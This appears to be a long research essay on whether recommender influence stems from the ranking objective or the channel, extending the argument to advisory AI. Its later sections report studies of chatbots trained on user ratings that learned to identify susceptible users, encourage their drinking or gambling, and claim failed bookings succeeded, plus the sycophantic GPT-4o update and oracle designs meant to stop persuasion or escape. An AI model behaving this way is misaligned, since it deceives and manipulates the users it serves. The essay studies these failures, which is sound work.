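Penalties on preference change and path-specific scoring both change a recommender's ranking objective, so they help only if the objective causes the problem. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in 2023 that many familiar pathologies of social media are "relatively direct consequences of engagement optimization". Germano and colleagues open their paper with that line and propose taxing likes and shares to make ranking posts by them less profitable for platforms. Taken strictly, this position implies that a feed with a different objective, or none, would be harmless.

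The rival position is that the information channel itself causes the influence. People pick up facts, habits and loyalties from whatever holds their attention, so a feed they read for an hour a day will influence them whatever it optimizes. A new objective might change the direction of the influence, but only closing the channel would end it.

The two positions lead to different predictions:

| Change | If the objective is responsible | If the channel is responsible |
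|---|---|---|
| New objective, same channel | The influence disappears | The influence continues, perhaps in another direction |
| Channel with no ranking | No influence | Influence |
| Channel removed | No more effect than a harmless objective would have | More effect than a change of objective |

### One channel, different objectives

The re-ranking experiments are the cleanest test of the first prediction, because participants kept the same platform and accounts. Piccardi and colleagues found that demoting hostile posts on X made people about two degrees warmer toward the other party, and that adding such posts made them colder by about the same amount. The five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced polarization slightly. These results show that changing what a ranking favours can change users' attitudes even when the channel stays the same.

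Removing the engagement objective didn't make feeds harmless. Meta's chronological feeds in 2020 contained less incivility but more posts from untrustworthy sources, and people's attitudes did not detectably change. Chronological feeds also favour whoever posts most often. Even a balanced feed can influence people, as the even mix did in the two-topic model.

The experiment on X is harder to interpret. Gauthier and colleagues note that the ranked feed reordered posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow. Switching it on therefore both changed the objective and widened the channel. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to show people the same mix of posts, from accounts they follow and accounts they don't, in chronological order.

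### A channel with no ranking

WhatsApp shows the messages in a group in the order they arrive, with no algorithm to promote any of them. Before a 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, India, the two leading parties set up thousands of WhatsApp groups for campaigning. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, recruited 3,056 WhatsApp users and offered them a link to a group run by one of the parties, chosen at random. Carney then randomly assigned those who clicked to the full group, a copy that forwarded only the party officials' posts, or no group.

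About four weeks later, just after the election, people in the full groups were better at telling true news from false, by 0.17 standard deviations. They had also moved toward the party whose group they joined, and most of the shift came from people who had started out indifferent between the parties. In the middle fifth of the sample, the party's relative rating rose by 0.20 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.36.

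The officials' posts had no significant effect by themselves. The full groups received an average of 113 posts a day, only seven of them from officials, and people in these groups were more likely to look at each message. Much of the influence thus seems to have come from ordinary members, even though no ranking amplified their posts.

This is good evidence that a channel can change political preferences without an engagement objective. It doesn't show that a channel will do so regardless of its content, because these groups existed to win votes. Selection happened when people joined a party's group, rather than when a program sorted the posts. A defender of the objective position could also point out that the groups did not increase hostility toward the other party's supporters, a harm that critics blame on engagement ranking.

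Cutting back on WhatsApp has had less effect on politics than joining a party's group. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports experiments in Brazil, India and South Africa that paid people to spend four weeks either avoiding multimedia content on WhatsApp or using the app for no more than ten minutes a day. Participants saw less misinformation and incivility, but also less political news. Their well-being improved, but their political attitudes did not change. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* reports another experiment in Brazil, in which seeing fewer false rumours had limited effects on beliefs and polarization. Joining a party's group may have more effect because it adds concentrated messaging from one side, whereas cutting back removes a mixture of politics, family news and other content.

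### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

The most direct way to remove a channel is to pay people to deactivate their accounts. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues did this in an experiment with 2,897 Facebook users in the month before the 2018 US midterm elections. The Meta project used the same method on a larger scale in 2020. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who had all spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform.

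A random 27% of participants were offered $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups would go through deactivation. The comparison therefore covers the remaining five weeks.

Some people logged back in, and the payments reduced the share using the platform on a given day by about 83%. The researchers adjusted for this to estimate the effect of staying away completely. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations between the groups as assigned would become 0.05 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.06.

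The table gives the effects in standard deviations, except for votes, which count 1 for Trump, −1 for Biden and 0 otherwise. An asterisk marks results that were significant after correction for multiple tests:

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook (95% interval) | Leaving Instagram (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167* | −0.090* |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | 0.011 (−0.028 to 0.050) |
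| Affective polarization | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Issue polarization | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Net votes for Trump | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | 0.011 (−0.012 to 0.034) |

Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. This drop could have happened without anyone changing their mind, since someone without an active Facebook account can't post on Facebook. The vote estimate is equivalent to about 1.3 in every 100 participants switching from Trump to Biden, because each switch changes the score by 2.

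In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and affective polarization by 0.06, which was not. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the 2020 results differed because other sources saturated people with politics during the presidential race, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by about as much as the new rankings that Stray and colleagues tested (0.031 against 0.027), although those rankings altered only a few minutes of browsing a day. If the channel were responsible for most of the influence, removing it should have had a much larger effect than re-ranking it. However, the intervals are wide enough that one true effect could be several times the other, and the studies took place four years apart. Meta's chronological feed, tested on the same platform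 in the same autumn as the deactivation, had no significant effect on polarization. In the short term, the objective and the channel together apparently had little influence on this outcome.

### What else goes with an account

People who deactivate Facebook lose its ranking, but also friends' posts, groups, advertisements and an audience for their own opinions. The effects of these losses can cancel out. In 2020, people who deactivated Facebook became 0.098 standard deviations worse at recognising real news events. They may also have become better at rejecting false stories, though that estimate of 0.042 was not significant. Because these effects went in opposite directions, the overall knowledge score hardly changed.

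People who left one platform spent some of the freed time on others. Among participants who let the researchers track their apps, the comparison group spent about 43 minutes a day on Facebook. People who left Facebook spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social apps, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more on news apps. The comparison group spent about 16 minutes a day on Instagram, and people who left it also spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social apps. In Meta's chronological-feed experiment, too, users moved some of their time to other recommenders.

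Participants who left either platform also kept getting most of their political information. Participants reported getting it from television, news sites, friends and other sources about 26 times a week, and leaving either platform reduced this by only about one time a week. A small effect on attitudes is therefore compatible with a large influence from all these sources together.

Leaving had a clearer effect on mood. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports both effects during the 2022 French presidential election. We can't tell from these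 results whether people felt better because they escaped the ranking, because they saw less of their friends' lives, or because they did something more enjoyable instead.

CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, is running a two-week experiment in 23 countries on reducing social media use, with a planned sample of more than 8,000 people. It may show where these effects are larger, but it will remove the ranking and the rest of the platform together. A better test of the two positions would randomly assign people in one population to the usual ranking, the same posts in random order, or no platform, and block the obvious substitutes.

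### A simulated network without popularity ranking

Some effects, such as who becomes famous, depend on the whole network and can't appear when researchers alter a few people's feeds. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) studied these effects by simulating a platform with 500 users. A language model played each user, with a persona based on a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news headlines, reposted each other's posts and chose whom to follow.

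Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers. The paper describes this basic platform as having no engagement optimization, but strangers' posts were more likely to appear if other users had often reposted them, which is a simple popularity ranking. A variant of the simulation is a better test because it still showed five posts from strangers but put them in reverse-chronological order, which changed the objective without closing that part of the channel.

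The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and approaches 1 if one person has nearly all of them:

| Result | Popular strangers' posts | Newest strangers' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of followers (Gini) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts (Gini) | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Average followers per user | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
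| Partisan clustering | −0.84 | Not reduced |

The clustering score is the number of follows across party lines minus the number within parties, divided by the total. A score of −0.84 means that about 92% of follows were between members of the same party.

Popularity ranking thus produced much of the concentration of attention. If the same number of follows had been distributed at random, the Gini coefficient would have been about 0.2, well below 0.51. Partisan clustering didn't depend on the ranking, because the simulated users preferred to follow their own side. The view that the influence comes from the objective therefore explains the concentration fairly well but explains the clustering badly.

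More partisan users also had slightly more followers on the basic platform, and this link became stronger without popularity ranking. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are neutral. But the correlation on the basic platform was only 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was 0.01. A ranking that favoured empathy and reasoning weakened the link and reduced the share of follows within the same party to about 87%, but it concentrated attention slightly more.

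Clustering is also the result that simulated users are most likely to exaggerate. A language model told to play a Republican may act out a stereotype, and stereotyped partisans would follow their own side. The basic results were similar with two other language models, but those models may share the bias. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that such agents are black boxes and hard to calibrate against real behaviour. Their study also measured who followed and reposted whom, not whether anyone's opinions changed.

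A newer study, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), gives some support to the method. Researchers simulated 13,835 users and found that adding verified news to their feeds increased engagement with news. A comparable experiment on people found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. But it isn't surprising that people engage with more news when they see more of it, and predicting whom they will follow over thousands of steps is much harder.

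### How creators respond to ranking

People who want an audience adapt to whatever a ranking rewards, but both positions treat the supply of posts as fixed. After Facebook increased the weight on shares and reactions in 2018, its researchers found that publishers and political parties were "reorienting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which obtained the internal documents, reported that some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. In a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), Polish parties described the result as a "social civil war" online.

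Publishers complained too. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. Politicians and publishers have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own tone, but the parties' account is more believable because they also admitted changing their positions to get attention. Facebook replied that it had meant to promote posts that inspire interaction, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

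Creators may respond to what they think a ranking rewards, even if they are wrong. For *The Pin of Shame*, Shim and Jhaver (2025) interviewed creators who pin an offensive comment to the top of the discussion to shame its author publicly. Some hoped the algorithm would count the resulting argument as engagement and show the post to more people. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) cites earlier research in which creators who thought algorithms favoured controversy adjusted their content accordingly. If a platform stopped rewarding controversy, such creators might keep provoking people until they noticed the change.

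Ranking can also improve what people make. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model in which a platform shows some posts to people who don't value them enough to justify the time, because the extra audience encourages creators to do better work. Suppose a documentary is worth making only if 800 people watch it, but only 600 would find it worth their time. If the platform also shows it to 200 lukewarm viewers, the documentary gets made and the other 600 can watch it. The recommendation would look like a mistake in an experiment that measured only the lukewarm viewers' satisfaction.

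Experiments on individual users can't detect how people change their posts in response to a new ranking. Suppose a politician has 100,000 Facebook followers, and an experiment includes one user in 10,000. About ten of her followers take part, and five of them get a ranking that hides angry posts. She loses at most five readers for each angry post, so she has no reason to change her style. If Facebook gave everyone the new ranking, her angry posts would lose nearly their whole audience, and she might stop writing them.

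Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, calls this the difference between a local and a global intervention. The same problem arises in Felton's subject, teenagers' mental health, because a teenager who quits social media still lives among classmates who use it. One solution is a cluster-randomized trial, which assigns whole groups rather than individuals to a treatment. To capture creators' responses, each group would have to contain most of a creator's audience, such as all of a platform's users in one language. Few such groups exist, so the estimates would be imprecise.

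The closest thing to this so far is Facebook's 2018 change, which reached everyone at once. Germano and colleagues' surveys suggest that political extremism increased afterwards, but without random assignment they can't establish the cause. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes another study from that period with the same weakness. The researchers thought the change might have doubled the total shares of local Republican parties' posts compared with those of local Democratic parties, but found it difficult to be sure.

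### What users seek and what owners choose

Some of what people see comes from their own choices. In the YouTube study by Chen and colleagues, most views of extremist videos came from subscribers, and most posts people saw on Facebook in 2020 came from accounts they had chosen. According to Germano and colleagues, Braghieri and colleagues attribute 82% of the polarization in news consumption on Facebook to what the feed shows people. But a feed depends on whom its user has befriended and followed as well as on the ranking, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of ranking alone.

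The objective is partly a human choice, because to measure engagement, someone has to decide how many likes a share is worth and whether a stranger's reaction should count as much as a friend's. According to Germano and colleagues, Facebook's 2018 system multiplied reactions from people who weren't the user's friends by between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose one post has 10 reactions from friends and another has 30 from strangers. At 0.3, the strangers' reactions count as 9, so the first post ranks higher. At 0.5, they count as 15, so the second post ranks higher, even though both settings optimize engagement.

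Owners can also keep a setting after learning about its side effects. According to Newser's summary of the Journal's report, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce engagement. At other times, Meta has accepted limits on engagement, as when it demoted untrustworthy sources. An owner's politics can matter too, but they can't fully explain the rightward tilt of X's ranking, because Huszár and colleagues found it before Musk bought the company.

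### Dividing the influence

Influence comes from both the channel, which makes it possible, and the objective, which affects its direction. WhatsApp groups changed voters' preferences without a ranking objective, and re-ranking posts on X changed people's feelings without a new channel.

Randomized experiments support both parts of this account, with some qualifications. The deactivation results suggest that a channel's short-term influence on political attitudes can be very small, even when people spend most of an hour on it each day. The direction of influence also depends on both the objective and the people who supply the posts. On WhatsApp, it depended on which party's supporters were in the group.

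A long time horizon can also reward influence itself, and so can selection among many short-sighted versions of a recommender. The evidence for this still comes from proofs and simulations, not from experiments with people.

The evidence on creators falls between these two. Creators' own accounts and Facebook's internal documents indicate that ranking changes what creators produce, but no experiment has measured how much this affects their audiences. Without that measurement, a platform that replaces its engagement objective can test the new ranking on a sample of users, but it won't learn the full effect until creators have adapted.

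## What recommenders show about advisory AI

The argument from recommenders to advisory AI has two premises and a modest conclusion:

1. A recommender's only output is information shown to people.
2. Some recommenders have changed some of their users.
3. Therefore, a system whose only output is information can still change its users.

One sound example is enough to support the conclusion, which is only that a guarantee does not hold. The main evidence for the second premise is two experiments on X. In one, switching on the ranked feed changed people's opinions on current issues. In the other, raising or lowering hostile posts in the feed changed how warmly people felt toward the other party. The experiments used different methods and measured different attitudes, so the premise would still have support if either result turned out to be wrong.

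The same writers were active on the platform whichever feed a participant had, but the groups saw different posts from them because of the ranking. The persuasion therefore can't be attributed only to the people who wrote the posts.

The conclusion doesn't imply that every advisory system changes people, and it gives no estimate of how much a chatbot would.

### Which versions of the inertness claim survive

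The human-gate version, that nothing happens unless a person acts, holds for effects on the outside world, since nobody in these experiments followed an activist without choosing to. But a human check is less effective when the checker depends on the party being checked. If an accountant must sign every payment a company makes but knows only what the buyer tells her about the suppliers, she can refuse any payment, yet the buyer largely determines which ones she signs.

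Whether this version holds for effects on the reader depends on whether reading counts as acting. If it does, the version is true, but it is also true of every pamphlet, including propaganda. If it doesn't, the version fails for people who became angrier while scrolling past hostile posts, because they changed before they acted.

The claim that information-only systems leave their users' judgement unchanged is false in general, because recommenders can change users' policy priorities and feelings about the other party, which people use to decide how to vote. The evidence about tastes is weaker, since few experiments could distinguish a new taste from an old one. The claim can still be true of a particular system, and it probably is of a train timetable. But anyone who makes it about a new advisory AI needs evidence about that AI beyond the fact that it only displays text.

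The type of output doesn't show whether a system steers its users, either. The same 35 posts could come from a program that sorts by date or from one that sorts by expected replies, and only the second picks posts for their expected effect on what readers do. Whether a chatbot steers its users depends on what its developers reward in training and how they choose between finished versions, and two chatbots that look identical on screen may differ in both.

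### How assistants differ from feeds

Some differences suggest that an assistant will influence people less than a feed does. A feed shows people things they didn't ask for, and many open it out of habit several times a day. People usually go to an assistant with a question, so they have chosen the topic, and they can object to the answer or ask for the other side. A feed also consists of other people's posts, which show readers what others believe and approve of. Readers can follow the people who wrote them and keep seeing their posts long after the ranking has changed. An assistant's answer normally reaches only one person.

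Other differences point the opposite way. A ranker can only choose from a few thousand existing posts, nearly all written for a general audience. If none of them would persuade a particular nurse to gamble away her savings, the feed can't persuade her. An assistant can write an argument tailored to her, using what she has just said about her job and debts, and then answer her objections. The conversation is private, so no stranger will comment to point out a mistake. It may also take place just as she is deciding.

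Users choose what to ask an advisory AI about, which limits its influence over them. But someone who has asked for advice may be readier to take it than someone who has scrolled past it.

Developers can train assistants with the same loop they use for feeds. A feed shows posts, records users' reactions and trains on them. With a chatbot, a developer can record which replies get a thumbs-up and train the model to produce more like them. The loop requires only an output, a recorded reaction and an update that favours outputs with better reactions.

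### Training a chatbot for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this loop does to a language model. They note that companies already train recommenders in the same way. Their chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training made its replies almost entirely unproblematic at the start. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the latest version of the chatbot toward its best-rated replies and away from its worst-rated ones.

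They wrote about 128,000 opening prompts, with the help of another model, for four settings:

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a habit such as drinking or gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip or a table | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of it |
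| Advice on a risky act | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In this first test, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to identify those users from their background notes and encouraged their habits, while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice.

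A calculation with invented numbers shows why so small a group is worth targeting. Take 1,000 users, 20 of them susceptible. Sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% and 90%:

| Policy | Ordinary users | Susceptible users | Total thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for all | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Encouragement for all | 98 | 18 | 116 |
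| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Encouraging everybody would sharply lower the chatbot's ratings, but encouraging 20 people raises them. The gain is smaller for a smaller group but never becomes a loss, provided the model can distinguish the two kinds of user. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters pose less of this problem because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it.

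Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot trained on the filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to nudge users away from booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity found no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible.

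Therapy conversations lasted a single reply, so the chatbot gained nothing from later changes in the user. Like a myopic recommender, it chose whichever reply got the best immediate reaction. The setting with risky acts was closer to long-horizon optimization, because the chatbot could earn better ratings later by first getting the user to do something. The researchers admit that this setting was unrealistic. When they tried training over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot behaved no worse than it had with one or two.

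The experiment therefore bears on the no-steering version, since it shows that ordinary training can turn a fairly harmless adviser into one that picks its words for their effect. It can't test the unchanged-user version, because it had no human users. The susceptible users were invented, and nobody knows what share of real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviour, but all of them are weak by today's standards.

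### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A few months later, something similar happened in a real product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version, whose release began on 24 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

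OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight, much as X adds up weighted predictions. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It gave no weights, but invented scores show how this can happen:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count 0 | Total if thumbs count 1 |
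|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The main signal still favours the frank reply in the last column, but training now rewards the flattering one.

OpenAI's pre-release testing then failed to catch the sycophancy that training had produced. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. A company that compares versions by how much users like them can release a sycophantic model without intending to.

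The episode is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no measurements of how the update affected people. The episode does establish that user approval can influence the training of a widely used assistant and that the developer's checks can miss this influence.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should make flattery less rewarding if people tire of it. But a system that maximizes satisfaction over months can also gain by changing what satisfies people. Long-horizon recommenders have the same incentive.

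### What flattering assistants do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed things that users had done or planned to do. On everyday requests for advice, human advisers endorsed them 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 percentage points more. On 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had ruled against the author, the models took the author's side 51% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, is apparently a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of the paper's results on three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47).

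In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point further "in the right" on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also half a point less willing to apologize or make amends (0.22 to 0.75). Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

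Warning people that they are reading a machine's advice may not help. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and told others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them about as much as the supposed person's did.

These experiments compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. They measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check who later apologized.

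Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot and followed people for three weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The table compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one:

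| Outcome | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.37 points higher (7-point scale) | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 (7-point scale) | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | Not significant | −0.03 |
| Intellectual humility | Not significant | 0.01 |

The first row looks like a change in what people want, but people may instead have learned that a chatbot is pleasant to confide in. That would make them readier to confide in it again, even if they wanted the same things from a confidant as before. The timing fits this explanation, because the difference emerged early and then persisted, whereas a taste that grew with exposure should have kept rising. The fall in social satisfaction is harder to explain this way, since people were rating their contact with other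 humans. The researchers had listed that measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

In a separate study by the same team, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and picked one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flatterer, compared with the third expected by chance, so a developer who let users vote would have released it. People who chose the flatterer tended to say that it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot tended to praise its objectivity.

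Agreement can also distort beliefs about facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.

Even a careful reasoner can become overconfident when a chatbot keeps agreeing. Suppose someone gives an idea a 50% chance of being right and assumes that the chatbot judges each argument independently and correctly 70% of the time. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and three agreements in a row raise the probability to 93%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was right, the probability should have stayed at 50%.

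Knowing that a chatbot may flatter them protects users only partly. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users who suspected flattery quickly detected an extreme flatterer and grew sceptical. Flattery still made these users more likely to spiral into false beliefs, so a mild flatterer may be more dangerous than an extreme one. Real users often notice flattery too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who complained that ChatGPT's praise had become meaningless, and others who valued its support. Some realized only later that their confidence had rested on flattery, and then began to doubt their work.

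### An oracle scored on unread answers

If the problem comes from rewarding an AI for approval, a developer could stop doing so. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. They assumed the worst case, an oracle clever enough to persuade people to release it from confinement, but thought that news aggregators were already weak manipulative oracles.

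The oracle answers a question about some measurable quantity, F, such as a company's profit next year. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer o from everyone. It then waits for the true value and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, the oracle gets nothing and people read what it wrote:

reward = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. S is a score, such as the negative squared error, that is highest on average when o is the honest expected value. An answer that flatters or frightens readers earns nothing extra, because the score counts only when nobody reads the answer.

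In their demonstration, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. Take a company that would have earned 6:

| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

An oracle scored on answers that people read would learn to answer 10.5, which comes true because people believe it. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6. It doesn't steer people, but its answer is wrong once people read it. For some questions, this is the kind of answer the user wants. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a danger should lead people to act so that it doesn't come true.

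The design doesn't apply directly to a feed, because nobody can like a post that the system has hidden. It could score a related forecast, such as which topics a person will search for on their own next week. It works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can score later without anyone having seen them, which rules out questions like "Was I right to shout at my brother?"

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. In one example, they assume that a message of up to 5 bits, a choice among 32 options, is safe. By comparison, picking and ordering 35 posts from a pool of 2,000 takes about 380 bits, even though other people write every post.

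### Scientist AI

Bengio's Scientist AI, which the nonprofit LawZero is developing, extends the idea of removing the reward for influence to a general-purpose system. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, cites recommendation algorithms as a cautionary example. The core of the design is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

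The developers would first rewrite the training data. The Predictor would learn from the fact that a certain person wrote "the Earth is flat" on a certain date, instead of from the sentence alone. It would then have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, given the rest of the data and the reasons people have for saying such things. The aim is for the Predictor to explain what people write without imitating it.

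The second requirement, consequence invariance, matters most here. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that nothing in training depend on what happens after the system releases an answer. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the developers may not choose between versions based on how they perform with users. That rules out rewarding the system for thumbs-up ratings and running the kind of A/B test that led OpenAI to release its sycophantic model.

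Finally, a guardrail checks each answer. The Predictor estimates how likely the listed harms are if the system releases the answer and if it doesn't. If releasing it adds too much risk, the system returns "noprediction" instead.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose use would be too likely to cause a given harm despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

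R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and the paper gives no estimates. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards those errors. Both claims are plausible but still need experimental tests.

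Even an honest forecast can change what it forecasts. The designers address this by asking the Predictor conditional questions, such as what the company's profit would be if the system announced 6, or 10.5. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers is still an open problem. Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if announced, as in the earlier model of a feed that showed only a person's predicted favourite topic. A separate program then has to choose among them by explicit rules. People can inspect these rules, but whoever writes them is still choosing which future to bring about.

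### What these designs leave open

The table lists routes by which an advisory system might influence people, and what each design does about them if it works as intended:

| Route of influence | Counterfactual oracle | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards answers that please readers | Closed | Closed |
| Training rewards forecasts that make themselves true | Closed | Closed, but a separate program may choose among such forecasts |
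| Developers keep the version that users like best | Open | Closed |
| An honest answer changes the person who reads it | Open | Open, except for harms that the guardrail catches |
| The system makes an honest mistake | Open | Open |
| Someone uses the answers to manipulate others | Open | Open, though developers can restrict access |
| Later versions learn from a world that earlier answers changed | Mostly closed | Open |

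The last row concerns retraining. Bengio and colleagues let the next Predictor train on later events as ordinary observations. Training then gives no single version an incentive to influence anyone, but the sequence of versions can still shift people's tastes, as repeated retraining did in the two-topic model. The counterfactual oracle avoids most of this effect because it learns only from cases in which nobody saw its answer, though answers that people did read can still change the world it predicts.

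The guardrail may also miss effects that are tiny for each reader. Suppose an answer raises a person's chance of some harm from 1% to 1.01%. A check on that one release would probably let it through, but if a million people read the answer, about 100 more of them would be harmed. The designers could address this by defining the harm over all readers together, but only if they anticipated the problem.

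A company could also build a feed on top of an honest Predictor. The Predictor would estimate the probability that a person will reply if they see a post, and the steering would come from the weights the company put on such probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor inside an agent, and that the safety of such combinations is a separate question. Scientist AI is therefore a good answer to the worry that a predictor will acquire its own goals, but it doesn't prevent its owner from supplying them. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

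### Small effects and mass control

Most of the effects researchers have measured in recommenders are small, so a sceptic could accept the argument and still think it unimportant. The size of the effects does affect how much anyone should worry, though not whether a guarantee holds.

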